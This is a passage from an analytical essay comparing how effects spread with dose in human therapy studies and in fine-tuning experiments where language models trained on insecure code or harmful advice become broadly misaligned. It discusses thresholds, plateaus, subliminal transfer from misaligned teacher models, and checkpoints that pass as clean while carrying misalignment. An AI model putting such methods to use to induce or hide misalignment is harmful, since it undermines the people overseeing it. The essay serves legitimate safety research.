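In Forand and colleagues' study of online therapy, first responses reached the 90% mark between sessions 12 and 24, or three to six months at one session a week. In the studies that Roberts pooled, trait change levelled off after two or three months, so nearly all of it should be present when symptom relief reaches 90%. But the patients in Forand's study were not those in Roberts's, and neuroticism overlaps so much with depression that the two curves may partly describe the same change.

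For the speed training in ACTIVE, the calculation uses logarithms of the hazard ratios for dementia. The ratio was 1.01 for the group that had only the ten initial sessions and 0.75 for the group that also had boosters, so none of the final benefit was visible without boosters. The confidence interval for the group without boosters extends down to 0.81, which would be 73% of the final benefit. The estimate assumes that the ten sessions produced about 90% of the gain in visual speed, but boosters may have added more than the remaining 10%.

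The estimates for insecure code are better because Schreiber and Goldstein tracked both effects in the same runs. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run they plot, the alignment gap was still near zero when the model had learned 93% of the task. Spillover is harder to estimate in other runs. The second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 2.29 points (p = 0.010), which implies a standard error of about 0.89. If the noise was similar at earlier checkpoints, a gap of up to 1.74 points would not have been significant, so a checkpoint that passed as clean could have had three quarters of the final misalignment. The average of 93% task learning therefore cannot be converted into a share of spillover for all seven runs.

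The GPT-4o estimate uses learning rate as the dose. At the reduced rate, GPT-4o had 97.7% of its task performance and 24% of its final alignment gap, or 42% if the smaller of the two published gaps is right. At 90% of the task effect, the share of the alignment gap should be even lower.

Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose by about the same amount each time the training loss halved. On that pattern, a run that halves the loss would have 86% of its final misalignment when 90% of the fall in loss is complete, and a run that cuts the loss to a tenth would have 72%. These figures look much more like joint movement than the DeepSeek-V3.1 result does. Part of the difference comes from the choice of target measure, because a task score levels off while the loss can keep falling, so the same run could show a lag on one measure and joint movement on the other.

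Mixture experiments rarely measure both the target effect and the spillover across the same doses. Ouyang and colleagues did, but their paper's statements about low doses contradict each other.

### The same data, three patterns

People and models show a similar range of patterns. Training on insecure code produced a lag in DeepSeek-V3.1, while in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, task performance and truthfulness changed together. Seven other models trained on insecure code showed no detectable misalignment. In people, the results range from traits that change at least as early as symptoms to reasoning that does not improve after 20 sessions of memory training.

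In most cases where spillover moves with the target, the two are closely related. Neuroticism is close to depression, and reckless medical advice is close to test questions about human safety. Closely related measures tend to change together whatever the dose. Dementia and general alignment, the cases with a lag, are further from what the researchers trained. More distant effects may start later, but they are also usually smaller, and a small effect takes longer to detect even if it starts at the same time.

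Findings of no spillover have the same problem. In Dubiński and colleagues' study, models that gave many misaligned answers with a code template gave almost none to plain questions. The seven open models that passed Schreiber and Goldstein's test might have failed one that looked more like code.

### Thresholds

The best evidence of a threshold comes from DeepSeek-V3.1. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, so a judge's cut-off did not create the jump, and averaging over the 240 test sentences would only have made it look smoother. A steady rise should have been detectable by step 8 in both runs. The researchers set the dose, so self-selection isn't a problem. Still, the evidence comes from one model trained twice on one dataset.

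The thresholds in mixture experiments are less well established, although researchers set those doses too. At 5% bad data, Wang and colleagues found a more active toxic persona feature but no misaligned answers, and in other experiments changing the questions or prompt format moved the apparent threshold. The score cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned could explain the rest of the threshold effect. In the bell-curve example, a model whose mean score had fallen halfway from 90 to 50 would show only 4% of its final misalignment rate.

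Adding Nadaf's persona direction to a real model shows the same effect. On a bell curve, the four misalignment rates above zero, from 0.3% to 45.4%, lie 2.7, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.1 standard deviations below the mean. If the doses were evenly spaced, these values fit a fairly steady shift past a fixed cut-off. A random direction of the same size produced no misalignment at any dose, so the rise was not a general effect of disturbing the model. Fine-tuning may follow a different curve from adding a direction.

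Two papers tested how much the cut-off matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) re-scored 75 runs in which further training had mostly reduced misalignment. The average reduction was 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40, but at every cut-off at least 96% of the runs showed a reduction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that moving its cut-off between 50 and 90 changed the misalignment rates but not the overall difference before and after fine-tuning. Both results support claims about the direction of an effect, but neither paper used the re-scoring to test for a threshold. Since the cut-off changed the size of one effect fourfold, it could also change the shape of a curve.

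The human candidates for a threshold are ACTIVE and the Cambridge-Somerville summer camps. ACTIVE randomly assigned boosters to eligible people, but a straight line also fits its results, and a dementia diagnosis is a cut-off on what is usually a gradual decline. The Cambridge-Somerville study did not randomly assign summers at camp, and its analysis sorted the boys' adult outcomes into good and bad. Both cases are less convincing than DeepSeek-V3.1, though they don't rule out a human threshold.

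### Plateaus

Plateaus are more common than thresholds in both fields, and there are more ways to produce one by accident.

| Plateau | Could a cut-off or averaging produce it? | How was the dose set? |
|---|---|---|
| Depression scores in one British service, after 7 sessions | Averaging could, because fast improvers leave early | By patients and therapists |
| Personality traits, after two to three months of treatment | Averaging could, because short and long studies differ | It varied between studies |
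| Borderline personality disorder, 6 or 12 months of therapy | Averaging could hide patients who need longer | At random |
| Well-being, 10 or 30 minutes of meditation a day | Averaging could hide a modest benefit | At random |
| GPT-4o with the code template, 20 to 90% insecure code | Averaging could, because questions show different trends | By researchers |
| OLMo, 295 to 5,900 examples of bad career advice | Both could, and the number of steps also changed | By researchers |

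The randomized evidence on therapy is mixed. The simplest reading is that benefits plateaued in the borderline personality disorder trial and kept growing with dose in PsyDos, but each trial compared only two doses.

Dubiński and colleagues tested more doses, but they averaged results across questions, and at high shares of insecure code misalignment fell on some questions and jumped on others. Such an average can plateau even when misalignment doesn't plateau on any single question.

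Schedules can also flatten a curve, as a falling learning rate does for models. In PsyDos, sessions became half as frequent partway through treatment, so a plot of improvement against weeks may flatten even if each session helps as much as before.

### One patient, one run and the average

An average over training runs can hide differences between them, just as an average over patients can. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on insecure code, the last checkpoint without a detected loss of truthfulness was at step 20, when the model had learned the whole task. In the other run, it was at step 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the task. The average, 53%, is far from both results. Some papers report averages rather than individual runs. For example, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports the mean of three runs unless it states otherwise.

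However, patients differ before treatment begins, whereas runs with different seeds start from the same model and use the same examples, so they differ only through chance events in training. An average over seeds therefore smooths out chance, while an average over patients also mixes people who would need different amounts of therapy. The closest human counterpart to a second seed would be treating the same person again from the same starting point, which is impossible. A figure averaged over different models, such as the 93% for insecure code, is more like an average over patients.

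### Similarity as a rival to dose

Similarity between training and test may explain more of the differences in spillover than dose does. Psychologists have argued about this since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice on one task improves another only if the two share "identical elements".

In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved, but all except one improved more on new figures shaped like the practice rectangles than on figures of other shapes. Specific habits carried over, such as comparing a triangle with a remembered rectangle or correcting a tendency to guess too low. Thorndike and Woodworth inferred that the benefit shrinks to nothing as the new material becomes less similar to the practice material. They compared people only with their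 own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice.

In its simplest form, the theory makes a clear prediction on the common scale. If a fixed fraction of what someone learns also helps with another task, then:

spillover = overlap × target effect

The spillover curve has the same shape as the target curve, and overlap determines only its height, so spillover always reaches 90% of its final size when the target effect does. The theory can therefore explain why spillover fails to appear, but it can explain a true lag only if people learn the shared elements last. It can also explain an apparent lag. With an overlap of 20%, a target effect that grows to 1 standard deviation brings spillover of 0.2 standard deviations. If a test can detect only spillover of 0.15 standard deviations or more, spillover will seem to begin when learning is three quarters complete.

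Similarity has several dimensions. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci describe transfer along nine. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance measured, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the setting: subject, place, time, purpose, social situation, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. They argue that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided because studies differ on so many dimensions.

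Their scheme distinguishes between cases that are all called "far" transfer. The reasoning tests that followed working-memory training differed from it in skill, but often took place within weeks and in a similar setting. The dementia outcome in ACTIVE differed from the training in nearly every way and was measured up to 20 years later. If distance alone decided the outcome, spillover should have been more likely on the reasoning tests, yet only the dementia results showed any sign of it. Dementia may respond to something other than transfer of the trained skill, or the ACTIVE result may be due to chance.

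#### Misalignment as transfer

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to language models in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. The program of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper as *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*. They use "data-mediated transfer" to mean that the effect of harmful examples spreads unevenly, because it depends on the structure of the data and on what the model has already learned.

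Researchers combined each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summary), which gave 12 datasets of 4,100 training examples each. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one dataset at a time and tested them on all 12. Because the datasets were the same size, size can't explain why misalignment spread more to some tests than to others. Misalignment generally spread more to the same kind of request in another subject than to another kind of request in the same subject. It was also more common on prompts that left more room for a coherent harmful answer. For example, a request for financial advice leaves more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics.

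The pattern has exceptions. In a related experiment, a student model learned from the answers of a teacher model that had been misaligned on medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of requests for medical advice but only 45.2% of requests for financial tutoring. Some of the four kinds of request are more alike than others, since advice and tutoring can both tell the user what to do.

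Other students learned from misaligned teachers' answers to harmless prompts. For these students, the number of examples was a poor measure of dose because the type of data mattered more. Their misalignment rate reached 57.6% with 1,200 prompts on a broad range of subjects, but only 25.6% with 7,500 mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% before training.

Dose and similarity can also interact. Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which every task had two coherent answers, and trained a small model on it from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model to prefer the second answer in one domain. On the hardest task, the preference was 20% as strong in other domains as in the trained one if a third of the original training data had used the second answer, and 37% as strong if all of it had. Greater earlier exposure had increased the overlap between domains on this task, but it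 made little difference on the easiest one. The answers were not harmful in themselves, so this is evidence about how training generalizes, not about harm.

#### How far distance predicts the damage

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* makes the strongest case that similarity matters more than dose. It reports that answers were less harmful when prompts were further from the training data, with a correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the training created the pattern. Changing the format of the data from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping the content lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. Rao and colleagues' result on answer length also shows that a superficial feature can change how far the effects of training spread.

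The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each model's best layer. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so distance partly measured how much room a prompt left for a harmful answer. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers changed considerably, but distance did not predict those changes.

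*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested another possible measure of dose, how openly harmful the training examples are. Insecure code, the least explicit dataset, produced almost no broad misalignment. In order of increasing explicitness, bad medical advice produced a rate of 21.7%, financial advice 13.9%, and extreme sports advice 6.4%. More explicit harm therefore does not always bring more broad misalignment. The paper proposes that the rate depends on how close a model's natural way of learning the data lies to general misalignment, but four datasets that differ in many other ways cannot establish this.

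The closest comparison between people and models also concerns similarity rather than dose. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning a model on one trait also shifts the traits that occur with it in people. Predictions from human psychology correlated with the observed spillover at 0.32 across three models, and at 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly linked in people. The models' spillover patterns correlated with one another at 0.69, so even a second model would be an imperfect guide. Human personality partly indicates which traits spillover will affect, but this result doesn't show how much training it takes.

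### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the human studies measure improvement, while the fine-tuning studies measure harm. This affects the shape of the curves as well as their direction. Patients often enter treatment at a low point and have room to improve, while models usually start near the top of the alignment scale and can only fall. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models that started out better aligned tended to fall further after training on insecure code (r = −0.60). But starting alignment did not predict how much further a model fell after insecure code than after secure code (r = −0.15), so the pattern may reflect sensitivity to any fine-tuning.

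Some of the models' spillover may also come from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier training. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can overwrite safety behavior a model has already learned. A patient's conscientiousness is unlikely to improve that way. The Cambridge-Somerville study is closer to the model experiments because it found harm, but the program did not achieve its target effect, so there is no 90% mark to measure from.

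People also choose much of their change. Patients decide whether to seek help, which goals to pursue, how much to practise, and when to leave, whether because they have had enough or because they dislike a side effect. Even in a randomized trial, they may not keep to the dose they were offered; in PsyDos, many sought extra therapy. In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers set the data and the number of steps. A model's curve therefore shows the effect of a given dose, while a human curve often also reflects people's choices about treatment.

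Time between doses matters only for people. In the week between two sessions, a patient may forget what they learned, practise it, or lose a job, so ten sessions in ten days are a different dose from ten sessions in ten weeks. A model's weights do not change between training steps, however long the pause. For models, the order of the examples matters instead, because later steps can undo earlier ones.

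Researchers can question a saved checkpoint thousands of times without changing it, so they can trace a whole curve from one training run. Repeated testing can change people, who remember the questions, get better at the tests and may start to see themselves differently. A study that measured patients' traits before every session would give a much more detailed curve, but the repeated questionnaires could become part of the treatment.
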